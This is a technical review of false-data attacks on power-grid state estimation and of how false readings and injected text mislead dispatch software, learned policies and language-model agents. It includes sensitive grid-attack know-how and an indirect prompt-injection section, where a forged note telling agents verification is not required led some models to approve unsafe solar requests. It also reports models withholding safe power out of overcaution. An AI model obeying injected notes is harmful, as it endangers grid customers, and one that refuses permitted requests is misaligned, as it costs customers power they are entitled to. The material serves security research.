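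Some newer work assumes an attacker who knows less about the grid but has more access to its readings. Liu, Wu and Liu (2026), in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks*, study an attacker who has no model of the grid but can replace all the readings on their way to the control centre. That is a much greater intrusion than changing 10 meters. They also note that false readings of the 2009 kind can look unlike the grid's normal behaviour even when they are physically possible, so stronger detectors could catch them. All this evidence comes from mathematics and simulation. It establishes that the residual tests have a blind spot but gives little indication of how easily someone could exploit it on a working grid.

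### Why distribution grids are easier to deceive

False flow readings are harder to detect on distribution networks, because most of these networks are radial and few of their lines belong to a loop. It follows from Li and colleagues' argument that flow meters alone provide no check on a line outside any loop. If line 2–3 in the triangle were out of service, any pair of flow readings on the other two lines would be consistent. Only another kind of measurement, such as the load at the far end of a line, could expose a false reading.

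Utilities often lack that second reading because they have few instruments beyond the substation. *Learning-based State Estimation in Distribution Systems with Limited Real-Time Measurements* (2023) describes a 33-bus test network whose state has 65 unknowns. Only 43 measurements arrive in real time, too few for conventional estimation to run, and another 36 arrive late. *A Survey on State Estimation Techniques and Challenges in Smart Distribution Systems* (2018) points out that even a network with enough meters can have too few measurements when communications fail or lag.

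Engineers fill the gap with pseudo-measurements, which are forecasts or typical load profiles entered as if they were readings. *Enhancement of Distribution System State Estimation Using Pruned Physics-Aware Neural Networks* (2021) assumes errors of up to 50% for these, compared with 2% for smart meters that report every 15 minutes. *State and Topology Estimation for Unobservable Distribution Systems using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) warns that using them in real time can make the estimate worse. *Contextual Robust State Estimation in Distribution Systems* (2025) proposes a way to limit the damage to the estimate when the assumed spread of the forecasts is wrong.

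Forecasts let the estimator produce an answer, but they are too imprecise to reliably expose a false reading. Suppose a meter at the start of a side street reads 150 kW with a standard error of 2 kW, and the only other evidence is a forecast of 150 kW with a standard error of 30%, or 45 kW. If someone changes the reading to 180 kW, it differs from the forecast by 30 kW, which is well within the forecast's normal error, so the check raises no alarm. The estimator also gives the meter about 500 times as much weight as the forecast, so the estimate is 179.9 kW, almost exactly the false value.

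Statisticians call this influence *leverage*. The leverage of reading i, written ℓᵢ, is the share of any change in that reading that passes into its own estimated value. The remaining share, 1 − ℓᵢ, goes into its residual. Formally, ℓᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of H(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW. Each line meter in the triangle has a leverage of 1/6, which is why the 20 MW falsification moved the estimate for line 1–3 by only 3.3 MW and left a residual of 16.7 MW. The generator and load meters have a leverage of 1/2, and the side-street meter has a leverage of 0.998. A reading with a leverage of exactly 1 cannot be checked, because any change in it passes entirely into its estimate.

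Average leverage equals the number of unknowns divided by the number of measurements. In the triangle it is 2/6, or 0.33. On the 33-bus network it would be 65/79, or 0.82, even after the late readings arrived. With fewer measurements per unknown, each reading has more influence on the estimate and is harder to check against the others.

DER readings are an extreme case. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) simulated a 123-bus distribution network with 26 solar installations, using load forecasts with a 30% error as pseudo-measurements. The median share of a false change that appeared in the residual (1 − ℓ) was 1.0% for the solar units' active power readings, 2.4% for their reactive power readings, and 6.5% for the forecasts. The rest went into the estimate. The forecasts also have high leverage, but the utility produces them itself, while DER readings often arrive through outside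 companies' cloud services.

At these values, large errors can go undetected. Xia set the alarm threshold for the largest normalised residual at 4. Ignoring ordinary meter error, a single false reading reaches that threshold when it is wrong by 4/√(1 − ℓ) standard errors. This is about 4.4 standard errors, or 9 MW, for a line meter in the triangle, and 40 standard errors for a typical solar power reading in Xia's network. At the assumed accuracy, 40 standard errors equals 40% of the solar unit's rated output.

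False data is even harder to detect when an attacker changes many readings together. Xia simulated an attacker who controlled all the solar data and knew both the operator's model and the other measurements. The attacker tried to hide a coming breach of the voltage limit by making the predicted voltage appear 0.2% below the limit. In the median case this raised J by 0.9, when J was normally about 30 below its threshold. An attacker with access to only one aggregator's devices was easier to detect. The simulation used a single network and assumed a very well-informed attacker, so the result is closer to a worst case than a typical one.

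### Honest errors with the same effect

Ordinary faults, most simply old data, can produce the same false picture as a deliberate attack. Suppose the two loads in the triangle each drew 90 MW this morning, and the link to the control centre then froze. By the afternoon the loads are 30 and 150 MW, but the screen still shows the morning's six readings. These match the last column of the table, and J is again zero because the readings were all true at the same time. If only the line 1–3 meter had frozen at 90 MW, the tests would have caught it. A complete failure can therefore be harder to detect from the residual than a partial one, although checking the age of the data would reveal it if the readings carried time stamps.

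Errors can also occur in H itself. The estimator builds H from records of which switches are closed, so a wrong record makes it fit correct readings to the wrong grid. Suppose line 2–3 is open but the records show it closed. The true flows are now 30, 150 and 0 MW, all six meters read correctly, and J is 1,200. This triggers the alarm, but the three line meters tie for the largest normalised residual, which wrongly suggests that they are faulty. Software that repeatedly removed the worst reading and estimated again would discard all three line meters. It would finish with J at zero and estimated flows of 70, 110 and 40 MW. Line 1–3 would be carrying 150 MW, 40 MW more than the estimate.

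Sometimes a wrong switch record causes no alarm. If each load draws 90 MW, line 2–3 carries no power whether it is open or closed, so the readings are identical. If the line is open but recorded as closed, the flows on the screen would still be right, but contingency analysis would wrongly show that bus 3 could draw power through bus 2 if line 1–3 failed. Bus 3 would actually lose power. Liu, Ning and Reiter acknowledge that power engineers knew about undetectable errors of this kind by 1989, twenty years before their paper.

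An attacker could also make a correct record look wrong. Zhou, Cisneros-Saldana and Xie (2018), in *False Analog Data Injection Attack Towards Topology Errors*, showed on a 14-bus grid that false readings can look exactly like a switch error. In the triangle, with all lines in service and the original loads, the attacker would only need to change the three line readings to 30, 150 and 0 MW. The alarm would sound, and the obvious explanation would be that line 2–3 had opened without anyone updating the records. Once an operator changed the record to show the line as open, every reading would be consistent with it.

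Distribution records can also be wrong about which phase a customer is connected to, line impedances, voltage regulator settings and how each inverter should respond to voltage. Phases are the three separate conductors that deliver power, and a house or small solar unit usually connects to one of them. Xia introduced one such error at a time into the simulated network and considered requests to export more solar power that would in fact have broken the voltage limit. The table shows the share of these unsafe requests that a check based on the operator's model approved.

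| Error in the records | Approved without bad-data tests | Approved with them |
|---|---|---|
| Switch status | 44% | 0% |
| Phase label | 43% | 42% |
| Line impedance | 24% | 24% |
| Regulator setting | 19% | 14% |
| Inverter setting | 12% | 12% |

The tests caught the switch errors but hardly affected the rest. Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit, and each row is based on fewer than 100 unsafe cases, so the comparison between the two columns is more informative than the rates themselves, which are not failure rates for real networks. A wrong switch moves a whole section of the network and contradicts accurate meters, whereas a wrong phase label moves only one solar unit. The estimator can account for that small mismatch by adjusting the load forecasts, to which it already gives little weight.

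The tests that caught the switch errors also led the check to reject every safe request until someone corrected the records. Phase-label errors are harder to detect because smart meters inherit the same labels. An operator who used those meters to verify a measurement could read the correct voltage and assign it to the wrong phase.

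## How false data misleads an agent

In the three-bus grid, five false readings make each load appear to draw 90 MW and line 2–3 appear to carry nothing. Suppose a crew asks the control centre to switch off line 2–3 for maintenance, and line 1–3 has a rating of 120 MW. An agent that tests the request on the estimated grid finds no objection, because switching off an idle line changes no flows and line 1–3 would stay at 90 MW. In reality bus 3 draws 150 MW. Once line 2–3 opens, line 1–3 has to carry all of it, which is 25% above its rating. (With one of its three lines out, this grid could not meet the N−1 rule anyway, so the example considers only overloads.)

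This agent's decision would be right if its data were true, but false data can lead other agents to take actions that would be wrong even then. Which failure is more likely depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

### Optimisers and load redistribution

Suppose bus 3 has a small, expensive generator, and an optimiser chooses the cheapest safe output for both generators. If line 2–3 is out and the readings are correct, the optimiser would run the generator at bus 3 at 30 MW to keep line 1–3 at its 120 MW limit. With the false readings, it leaves that generator off because that is the cheapest way to supply two loads of 90 MW. The optimiser calculates correctly from the false readings, but its decision overloads line 1–3 by 30 MW.

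Researchers call this kind of falsification load redistribution, and Yuan, Li and Ren were the first to study it, in 2011. *A Taxonomy of Data Attacks in Power Systems* (2020) defines it as raising the load readings at some buses, lowering them at others by the same total, and altering the flow readings to match. According to *An Enhanced Energy Management System Including a Real-Time Load-Redistribution Threat Analysis Tool* (2020), attackers in these studies don't change the readings for generators or for buses with no load or generator, because doing so would make detection more likely.

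In some studies the false loads are meant to raise the cost of running the grid, and in others to overload a chosen line. In the three-bus grid, readings that put bus 3 at 170 MW and bus 2 at 10 MW would make the optimiser run the expensive generator at 50 MW, 20 MW more than necessary. If that generator were unavailable, the software might disconnect customers who could have kept their supply.

To overload a line, the attacker has to predict how the dispatch software will respond. *A Verifiable Framework for Cyber-Physical Attacks and Countermeasures* (2021) therefore treats the attack as one optimisation inside another. The attacker searches for the false loads that put the most power on the target line, and for each candidate calculates the dispatch that the operator's software would produce. After the new dispatch, the contingency analysis the operator sees gives different results from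 an analysis of the actual flows.

Staff may notice a load reading that changes too much. The false readings in the three-bus grid triple the reported load at bus 2, which would look strange on most days. Studies usually limit the change, and the *Taxonomy* cites one that allowed load readings to change by up to 20% and others that allowed 50%. A 20% limit would let the attacker shift only 6 MW of reported load to bus 2. The optimiser would then receive a reading of 144 MW at bus 3 and run the local generator at 24 MW, leaving line 1–3 at 126 MW, or 5% over its rating. With a 50% limit, the line would carry 135 MW. Under either limit, an agent would reject the maintenance request if the local generator were unavailable, because even the false readings would show an overload. On a larger grid, though, an attacker can combine small changes at many buses.

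These studies concern conventional dispatch software, but their results also apply to a language-model agent that calls such software as a tool. Given the same false loads, the tool would return the same dispatch, and the agent could support that dispatch by citing a calculation that was carried out correctly.

### Learned policies and small changes in their inputs

A policy is the rule a reinforcement-learning agent uses to turn readings into an action. An optimiser's dispatch is at least right for the false loads, whereas a learned policy's action may not be right even for those, because a small change in the readings can make the policy choose an action that suits neither the real grid nor the one the false data describes.

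Many of these agents score every action and choose the one with the highest score. Suppose the best action scores 10.0, the next scores 9.8, and the agent receives 100 readings. If a small change to each reading shifts the difference by 0.003 in favor of the second action, the total shift is 0.3, which exceeds the gap of 0.2, and the agent switches to that action. Random errors of the same size would mostly cancel, typically shifting the difference by about 0.03. An attacker therefore needs to know which direction to change each reading, and can estimate this by observing how the agent responds to slightly different inputs.

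*Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (Chen, Arnold and colleagues, 2021) tested this on agents that switch lines and agents that control voltage. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tested a line-switching agent from the family of contests that RTE runs. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) studied an agent that sets inverters, batteries and other voltage equipment once an hour. In all three studies, the attacker altered only the data the agent received, and the simulated grid then responded to the agent's action.

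| Study | Grid and task | Change to the readings | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Contest grid, line switching | Targeted, up to 5% | Average reward fell from 202 to 42 |
| Chen and colleagues | 39 buses, voltage control | Targeted, up to 5% | Average reward fell from −1.4 to −8.2 |
| Tjhay and colleagues | 14 buses, line switching | Targeted, up to 10% | Reward and survival time stayed above 90% of normal |
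| Tjhay and colleagues | 14 buses, line switching | Chosen by a learned attacker, which could also blank readings or make them huge | Reward and survival time fell below 30% of normal |
| Chung and Zhang | 123 buses, voltage control | Targeted, up to 10% of nominal voltage | Voltage violations per hourly step rose from 0.54 to 4.53 |

The results differ a great deal. In Chen and colleagues' switching test, random errors reduced the reward only to 169, so most of the harm came from the targeting. But their agent was already weak, lasting about 18 steps on average before the grid failed, and its results varied widely from run to run. Tjhay and colleagues used a stronger agent in episodes of up to 8,064 steps. Targeted changes of up to 10% altered fewer than 2 of its actions in every 1,000 steps. The learned attacker altered 53 in every 1,000, but it could choose when to act and had more kinds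 of change available, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the damage came from timing.

In the voltage test on the 39-bus grid, the better of two learned agents scored −1.42 with correct data, and a conventional controller that used an approximate model of the grid scored −1.41. Targeted changes to the data lowered the learned agent's score to −8.21 and the conventional controller's to −2.44. This is the best evidence in these studies that learning itself adds a weakness, because the two controllers performed equally well on correct data.

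It is less clear that such changes would get past the usual data checks. None of the three studies ran the altered readings through a bad-data test. Those tests most easily catch readings that are zero or enormous, so the learned attacker might be much less successful on a grid with a working estimator. Smaller changes may pass, depending on their size. In the three-bus grid, a 5% error in the line 1–3 reading alone gives a J of about 6, which is below the threshold of 13.3 and passes the test, while a 10% error gives about 25 and fails. Changes designed to confuse a neural network also need not be consistent with one another, and a check that compares readings would detect the inconsistency.

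Chung and Zhang's changes to the readings are also large compared with the network's voltage limits. Voltage should stay within 5% of its nominal value, so an attacker who can shift a reading by 10% can make a healthy voltage look like a serious fault. A fixed-rule regulator would also respond to such a reading, but the study doesn't include one for comparison. The attacker also had full access to the policy's internal values. Even with correct data, the agent broke the limit about once every two hours.

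False data that changes an agent's actions may do little harm. Broda-Milian, Dagdougui and Al-Mallah (2024), in *A Novel Bifurcation Method for Observation Perturbation Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked an agent that charges and discharges a building's battery. One attack altered nearly every action but had a relatively small effect on power consumption, because most of the new actions were close to the old ones. Another more than tripled consumption but obviously distorted the data. When an agent trained with the same learning method chose from a fixed set of charging levels instead of a continuous range, the effect of the attack fell by about three-quarters.

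Training an agent on false data can also help. Chung and Zhang trained a second agent on readings altered by the stronger of their two attack methods, and it had no voltage violations under either method. An agent trained only against the weaker method still had 257 violations under the stronger one, so a utility would have to guess well about which attacks it might face.

It is also hard to tell from most of these results how customers would be affected. In *Safety Assurance of AI-Enabled Power Cyber-Physical Systems*, Xie criticises research in this field for relying on offline accuracy and limited simulations without working out how a model's error would affect voltage, frequency or reserves. For example, a fall in reward from 202 to 42 shows that the agent did much worse at its task, but not how many people would have lost power.

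### False numbers and false text

A language-model agent reads numbers as well as text such as maintenance tickets, alarm messages, operating procedures and notes from other companies. Either can be false, but false numbers affect the agent differently from false text.

A false sensor reading changes the agent's estimate of the grid's condition. The reading usually has to pass the data checks first, and then it goes through a tool, such as a power-flow program, whose rules the agent cannot change.

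False text can change what the agent does with correct numbers. Suppose all six meters in the three-bus grid are right, but the maintenance ticket for line 2–3 includes a false note saying that an engineer has already checked the flows. If the agent runs the power-flow program anyway, it will find 150 MW on line 1–3 and refuse the request. If it skips that step because of the note, it will approve the request, and no data check will catch the mistake, because state estimation computes residuals only for measurements, and those are correct.

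The technical name for this is indirect prompt injection. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) attributes it to a mismatch of authority, in which the agent follows retrieved information as if it were an instruction, although whoever wrote it has no right to direct the agent. Ordinary software keeps data and instructions separate, so a voltage reading cannot become a command, but a language model receives both as one stream of text and has to infer which is which. According to *AgentSys* (2026), injected text can also change which tools an agent uses and persist in the agent's working memory.

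Many control-room documents could carry such text. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a set of tests for agents that run communication networks, plants false text in ticket notes, monitoring alerts, procedures and chat messages. The text may give a direct order, or claim that someone has approved a change, that there is an emergency, or that the equipment's manufacturer requires the change. Some scenarios contain a genuine approval, backed by a trusted change ticket. An agent that ignored every note would fail those, so agents must tell real approvals from forged ones. The benchmark doesn't cover grid control, but power companies use similar documents.

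In *Risks of Practicing Large Language Models in Smart Grid*, Li, Yang and Sun (2024) report the most direct test with energy data. They gave five language models 423 short public messages and asked whether each described an incident at a renewable energy site. The models were right 89% to 94% of the time. The researchers then added a sentence to each message telling the model either which answer to give or to reverse its answer, and accuracy fell to between 33% and 59%. When the sentence asked for "no", all five models answered "no" to every message, including those that reported real incidents.

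In a second test, the models were given a table of smart-meter statistics and told to provide only summaries. All five refused a plain request for the data in all 100 tests, but released all of it in all 100 when the request took a different form. The table came from public records, but if a real assistant had access to the network's layout, the same weakness could give an attacker some of the knowledge needed to falsify readings consistently.

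The models in that study, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0, are now old, and sorting news is very different from operating equipment. The models also had no tools for checking a message against other information.

False numbers can also come from another agent. *GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) simulated a chain of three agents on a rural distribution network. The first forecast load and solar output, the second estimated voltages, and the third decided how to run batteries and limit generation, each taking the previous agent's output as fact. Errors inserted into the first two agents led to an unsafe action in only 3 of 257 episodes. Most unsafe actions came from errors in the last agent's own output. In the worst case, an error in units or scale pushed voltage to 6.7% above nominal, against a limit of 5%, while every meter read correctly. Early errors in such a chain often have little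 effect by the end, at least on this network, but no later step reduces the effect of the last agent's errors.

### Claude models and solar export requests

Xia's study of the simulated 123-bus network includes the closest test of language-model agents making a grid decision on false data. In each case, two to five solar installations sent requests to export more power. The operator had restricted them to a fifth or less of their available power. Extra solar power raises the local voltage, which must stay within 5% of nominal. Safe requests would have brought the highest voltage to between 4% and 4.95% above nominal, and unsafe ones to between 5.05% and 6.5%, so every case was close to the 5% limit.

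On 4 November 2026, Xia gave the requests to three Claude models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. Each could run the state estimator and use a computer model of the network to predict a request's effect. It could also take up to 12 smart-meter readings and make one trial increase of at most half the amount requested. It then approved the request in full or in part, rejected it, or passed it to a person. Labels on the tools' output showed the source of each piece of data.

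The cases had correct data, false solar data, or correct data with a wrong phase label in the records. Xia used two simulated attackers on the same cases to produce the false data. One hid the coming voltage violation as far as the data checks allowed, and the other changed the estimate just enough to make the request look safe. Neither could alter the smart-meter readings. In some runs with false data, the request also included a note from the aggregator that verification was not required.

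Two scripts served as comparisons. One used only the estimate and the network model, and the other followed fixed rules for checking smart meters and making a trial increase. The table shows how many unsafe requests ended in a voltage violation when nothing outside the decision-maker checked its decision. The last column shows the share of the requested power that the decision-maker released when the data were correct and the request was safe.

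| Decision-maker | Deeply hidden | Barely hidden | False data with note | Wrong phase label | Safe power released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script using the estimate | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 29 of 29 | 13 of 23 | 100% |
| Script using the checking rules | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 6 of 23 | 87% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 4 of 23 | 73% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 1 of 29 | 1 of 23 | 76% |
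| Opus 5.5 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 29 | 0 of 23 | 68% |

Xia had expected the models to fail as the first script did, since they had the same estimate. Instead, they read smart meters in 89% to 100% of episodes without being told to. Under false data, they cited meter readings above the estimate near the solar sites and then reduced the request, rejected it or passed it on. Across both attackers and all three models, none of the 174 unsafe requests ended in a violation. Xia calculates that a true failure rate of up to 2.1% would be consistent with this result. The uncertainty is probably greater, because the 174 decisions came from only 29 different grid situations.

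The note had a small effect. Haiku approved two unsafe requests in full without reading any meters. Sonnet approved one after using all 12 of its readings at the solar sites, although the network model predicted the largest voltage rise elsewhere. Xia says the note switched off the check for two of the three models. That fits Haiku, but Sonnet did check and took its readings in the wrong places. Sonnet's mistake could have happened by chance, since there was only one such case and each request was run once.

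Wrong phase labels were harder to handle because smart meters share that error. Haiku had 4 violations and Sonnet had 1, still fewer than the 13 for the script that relied on the estimate.

Xia got mixed results from putting the checking rules in the prompt. Under false data, no model approved an unsafe request in full, with or without the note, though Opus approved one in part and exceeded the voltage limit by 0.04%. With wrong phase labels, Haiku's violations fell from 4 to 1, but Sonnet's rose from 1 to 4 and Opus's from 0 to 2. The changes for Haiku and Sonnet are too small to be statistically significant, but they are plausible because all those approvals had passed the rules as written, and the script that followed the rules exactly did worse.

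The models were too cautious on safe requests with correct data. They released only 68% to 76% of the power, mainly because they approved only part of a request. Customers would have lost about a quarter to a third of the solar output that the network could have taken. Checking with a trial increase also carried a small risk. In 7 of the 1,027 episodes in which a model made one, the trial itself pushed voltage above the limit, by 0.07% at most.

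These results come from a single-author preprint that tested one family of models on one simulated network, with at most 50 cases in each group. Xia designed the tools, and the attackers did not adapt to the models' checks. Most importantly, the models had a tool for reading a second, uncorrupted source of data. In the three-bus grid, an agent without such a source would have nothing to check the false readings against.

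### Compared with a person or a fixed program

AI agents can act on false data faster than a person can, but so can automatic generation control, which adjusts generator output every few seconds. Language-model agents are slower than that, and those that check sensor data against on-demand smart-meter readings will be slower still, because the readings take minutes to arrive. An agent that had to relieve an overload sooner would have to decide without them.

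Repeated errors are a stronger reason for concern. If one company supplies the same learned policy to many districts, the same false inputs will produce the same actions in all of them, whereas operators in separate control rooms would probably not all make the same mistake. A fixed program also repeats its errors, but they are easier to predict. Language models vary more from case to case, but at Haiku's rate of 2 in 29, attaching the same note to 1,000 unsafe requests would still lead to about 70 wrong approvals. Two cases are far too few to establish that rate, and Xia's experiment didn't test many sites at once.

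The language models differed most from a program that relies on the estimate in their cross-checking. The Claude models compared the estimate with smart meters, much as an experienced operator who doubts a reading can telephone the substation. Xia did not test human operators on the same requests, so it isn't known whether people would have caught more of the false data or been less affected by the note.

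A fixed program can also cross-check data if an engineer writes the rules for it. The script with the checking rules had no violations under false data and released more safe power than any of the models did without those rules. The note did not affect the script, which had no step for reading notes. The script did worse than the models only when the phase labels were wrong. A few lines of ordinary code may therefore protect the grid better than an agent's judgement against a danger that engineers have already identified. The models had the advantage of cross-checking without a written rule, but nothing ensured that they would do it every time.

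## How one wrong action spreads through a grid

When the agent in the three-bus example switches off line 2–3, line 1–3 has to carry 150 MW but is rated for 120 MW. The physics of the network and the settings of its relays determine what happens next. A failure can spread by overloading other lines, pushing voltage out of range, or upsetting the balance between supply and demand, and one event can involve all three.

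### Overload cascades

When a line goes out of service, the power it carried moves to other paths. Engineers calculate the shift with line outage distribution factors (LODFs). If line j goes out, the new flow on line i is

f_i = f_i⁰ + LODF_ij × f_j⁰

where f_i⁰ and f_j⁰ are the flows before the outage. A factor of 0.5 means that half the flow on line j moves to line i. *Cascading Failure Mitigation via Transmission Switching* (2018) points out that large factors, positive or negative, make a cascade more likely, because each outage then puts more load on some other line.

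In the three-bus grid, losing line 2–3 leaves only one route to bus 3, so line 1–3 has a factor of 1. Line 1–2 has a factor of −1 because it no longer carries power bound for bus 3. Line 2–3 was actually carrying 40 MW, so the flow on line 1–3 rises from 110 to 150 MW and the flow on line 1–2 falls from 70 to 30 MW. The agent used the same factors, but its data showed line 2–3 carrying nothing, so it predicted no change.

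The factors depend on the layout of the grid and the properties of its lines. *Failure Localization in Power Systems via Tree Partitions* (2018) notes that they do not depend on how much power people are using. False meter readings therefore falsify only the flows that the factors multiply. A wrong switch record is worse in this respect because it makes the factors themselves wrong.

The relay on line 1–3 measures the real current. Relays that guard against overheating usually have an inverse-time delay, so they act sooner when the overload is heavier, according to Dai, Preece and Panteli (2022) in *Benefits and Challenges of Dynamic Modelling of Cascading Failures in Power Systems*. An overload of 25% might leave enough time for someone to close line 2–3 again. But nobody looking at the false readings would have a reason to do so, because the same values are still consistent after the switching.

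When the relay opens line 1–3, bus 3 loses its last connection, cutting off 150 of the grid's 180 MW of demand. This prevents damage to the line but makes the outage larger. The generator is still producing 180 MW for a load of 30 MW, so it speeds up, and its governor has to cut output by five-sixths very quickly. If another relay disconnects the generator for running too fast, bus 2 loses power as well.

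On a large meshed grid, the next line to fail may be far from the first. *Cascading Failures in Power Grids* (Soltan, Mazauric and Zussman, 2014) argues that this is why epidemic models, in which failures spread from neighbour to neighbour, describe blackouts poorly. *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2020) shows how a grid's layout determines which distant lines an outage can affect.

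That dependence on layout also makes it possible to contain failures. *Failure Localization in Power Systems via Tree Partitions* shows that temporarily switching off a very small share of lines can divide a grid into regions that confine the effects of an outage. Switching off a line can therefore limit a cascade, but an agent acting on false data might start one by doing the same.

### A corridor of five lines

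The three-bus grid fails immediately because it has no spare capacity. On a grid that meets the N−1 rule, a wrong action may do no visible harm until something else goes wrong.

Suppose five identical lines, each rated at 250 MW, connect a group of power stations to a city. Together they carry 1,000 MW, or 200 MW each. If one fails, the other four carry 250 MW each, exactly their rating, so the corridor is secure.

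Now suppose false data shows the corridor carrying only 700 MW, and a crew asks an agent to switch off one line for maintenance. The agent calculates that the remaining four would carry 175 MW each. It also calculates that if one of those failed, the other three would carry 233 MW each, still within their rating, so it approves the request.

| Lines in service | Flow per line in the agent's data | Real flow per line | Real flow as share of rating |
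|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 140 MW | 200 MW | 80% |
| 4 | 175 MW | 250 MW | 100% |
| 3 | 233 MW | 333 MW | 133% |
| 2 | 350 MW | 500 MW | 200% |
| 1 | 700 MW | 1,000 MW | 400% |

After the switching, each of the four remaining lines actually carries 250 MW, which is within its rating, so no relay acts. Hours later, lightning knocks out one of the lines, and the other three carry 333 MW each. If a relay then disconnects one of them, the last two carry 500 MW each, and the corridor will probably fail completely. Without the false data, all five lines would have been in service and the corridor would have survived the lightning strike.

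The falsification did not have to be as large as 30%. Three lines can safely carry 750 MW between them, so any reading below that would have passed the agent's check.

This sequence could also stop in several ways. If a correct reading arrived before the lightning strike, an operator could see that the corridor was no longer secure and put the fifth line back in service. Lines with an emergency rating above 333 MW could carry the extra load while operators adjusted generation. But operators would have to know about the overload, and if the readings were still 30% too low, their screens would show three apparently normal lines at 233 MW each.

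Each outage leaves fewer lines to share the load of the next. If five lines share load equally, the first failure adds a quarter of the lost flow to each surviving line. The second adds a third, the third adds half, and the fourth shifts all of the lost flow onto the last line. Relays also act sooner when overloads are heavier, so an overload cascade can speed up as it goes.

### Voltage cascades

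Each line uses reactive power roughly in proportion to the square of its current. When the corridor shrinks from five lines to three, the total current stays about the same, so each line carries more, and together they use about two-thirds more reactive power. If nearby generators cannot supply the difference, voltage in the city falls.

When voltage falls, a generator's voltage regulator makes it produce more reactive power. A limiter caps this output to keep the generator from overheating. Once one generator reaches its limit, its neighbours have to supply more and may reach theirs. If voltage drops below a critical level, relays disconnect blocks of customers until it recovers. This can stop a collapse, but it causes a local outage.

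High voltage can also spread a failure. Capacitor banks raise voltage, which is useful when demand is heavy, but they can push it above its normal range when a lot of demand disappears. Equipment that disconnects itself to avoid damage then removes more demand, and voltage rises further. An agent that received false low-voltage readings could start this sequence by switching in capacitors the grid did not need.

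### Frequency cascades

If the whole corridor fails, the city is suddenly 1,000 MW short and the power stations have a 1,000 MW surplus. If nothing else connects the two sides, frequency falls in the city and rises at the power stations.

If low-frequency relays disconnect enough customers quickly, the generators in the city keep running, and operators can restore power from there. If they don't, frequency keeps falling, generators disconnect to avoid damage, and the shortage gets worse. On the other side, where there is a surplus, relays may disconnect generators because frequency is too high. If they disconnect too many, the surplus becomes a shortage.

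How fast a wrong action spreads depends on inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning machines to keep turning at the same speed. Wind and solar plants connect through electronic converters, which add no inertia unless engineers design them to. Dai and colleagues warn that with less inertia, frequency can change fast enough to make controls and relays designed for an older grid operate wrongly.

### When data centres disconnect together

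In recent events in Virginia, voltage changes spread a failure across the grid. The events involved no false data, and no source attributes them to an AI agent, but they show how much demand can disappear when many sites react to the same signal.

NERC's *Incident Review* describes how a lightning arrester failed on a 230,000-volt line on 10 July 2024. Relays correctly disconnected the line within 42 milliseconds. Because many faults on overhead lines are temporary, automatic controls then tried to put the line back into service, with three attempts scheduled at each end. This fault was permanent, so each time a control reconnected the line, the fault returned and relays had to disconnect the line again. Voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds, to between 25% and 40% of normal, and each dip lasted no more than 66 milliseconds.

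Data centres have batteries and generators to carry them through such dips. Some also have a control that counts dips and typically moves the site to backup power after three in one minute, then keeps it there until staff reconnect it by hand. About 1,260 MW of demand left the grid when the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first. The total loss was about 1,500 MW across 60 connection points and 25 substations, according to Willkie's *FERC Orders New Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Other Computational Loads* (2026). Most of that demand stayed off the grid for hours.

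The relays worked correctly and protected the line, the reconnection attempts followed their settings, and the data centres protected their computers. The loss came from the combination of these actions, which grid operators had not anticipated. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and voltage to 7% above nominal, so operators switched out capacitors to bring voltage down.

A larger event followed on 22 July 2026, when a conductor overheated at a badly tightened connection and pulled loose from a line belonging to Dominion, a Virginia utility. PJM, which operates the transmission grid for much of the eastern United States, reports that about 3,800 MW of data-centre demand left the grid in two waves. The timeline comes from Wharton's presentation *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (2026), which includes Dominion's preliminary findings.

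| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 07:56:09 | Relays open the faulted line, and the first attempt to reconnect it fails |
| 07:56:25–07:56:30 | Further attempts at each end fail |
| 07:56:33 | 2,970 MW of demand leaves the grid, and voltage rises |
| 07:57:25–07:57:30 | The last attempts fail, and the line stays out |
| 07:57:40 | Another 1,099 MW leaves |
| 07:57:40–07:58:14 | Three capacitor banks disconnect |
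| 07:59:05–07:59:55 | Two reactors, which lower voltage, connect |

PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage that the first one caused. This is a short cascade, in which one group of customers disconnected and thereby gave another group a reason to do the same. (The two waves add up to more than the net fall in demand, and the figures are still preliminary.)

Frequency peaked at 60.092 hertz, about twice the deviation of 2024. PJM lowered generation and brought its area control error back within limits in nine minutes, against an allowed 30. The data centres returned within half an hour, and PJM reports no significant effect on reliability, so the event was at most a near miss. Still, one loose conductor led to the loss of nearly 4% of PJM's demand.

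Other industries' equipment can behave the same way. NERC's *Incident Review* (2026) describes crypto-mining sites that cut their demand during faults that relays cleared normally. PJM had similar trouble with wind and solar plants whose inverters disconnected during minor disturbances. In 2019 it approved voluntary guidelines for these plants to stay connected (called ride-through).

Mandatory rules for large computing sites are not yet in place. In July 2026, the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to file its first standards by the end of the year. According to PJM, these will not set minimum ride-through requirements, which it expects in 2027. *Large Load Risk* (Henry, 2026) explains that a NERC working group has proposed using recent Texas rules as a starting point. The Texas rules also limit how fast a site may reconnect, because thousands of megawatts returning at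 once would disturb the grid too.

### From local decisions to the bulk grid

Most wrong decisions on a distribution network have local effects. If an agent opens the wrong switch on a radial line, the customers beyond it lose power, but their load does not shift to a parallel line. If restoration software moves a district to a neighbouring line that is already full, that line may disconnect as well. Thousands of people could lose power with little effect on the transmission grid.

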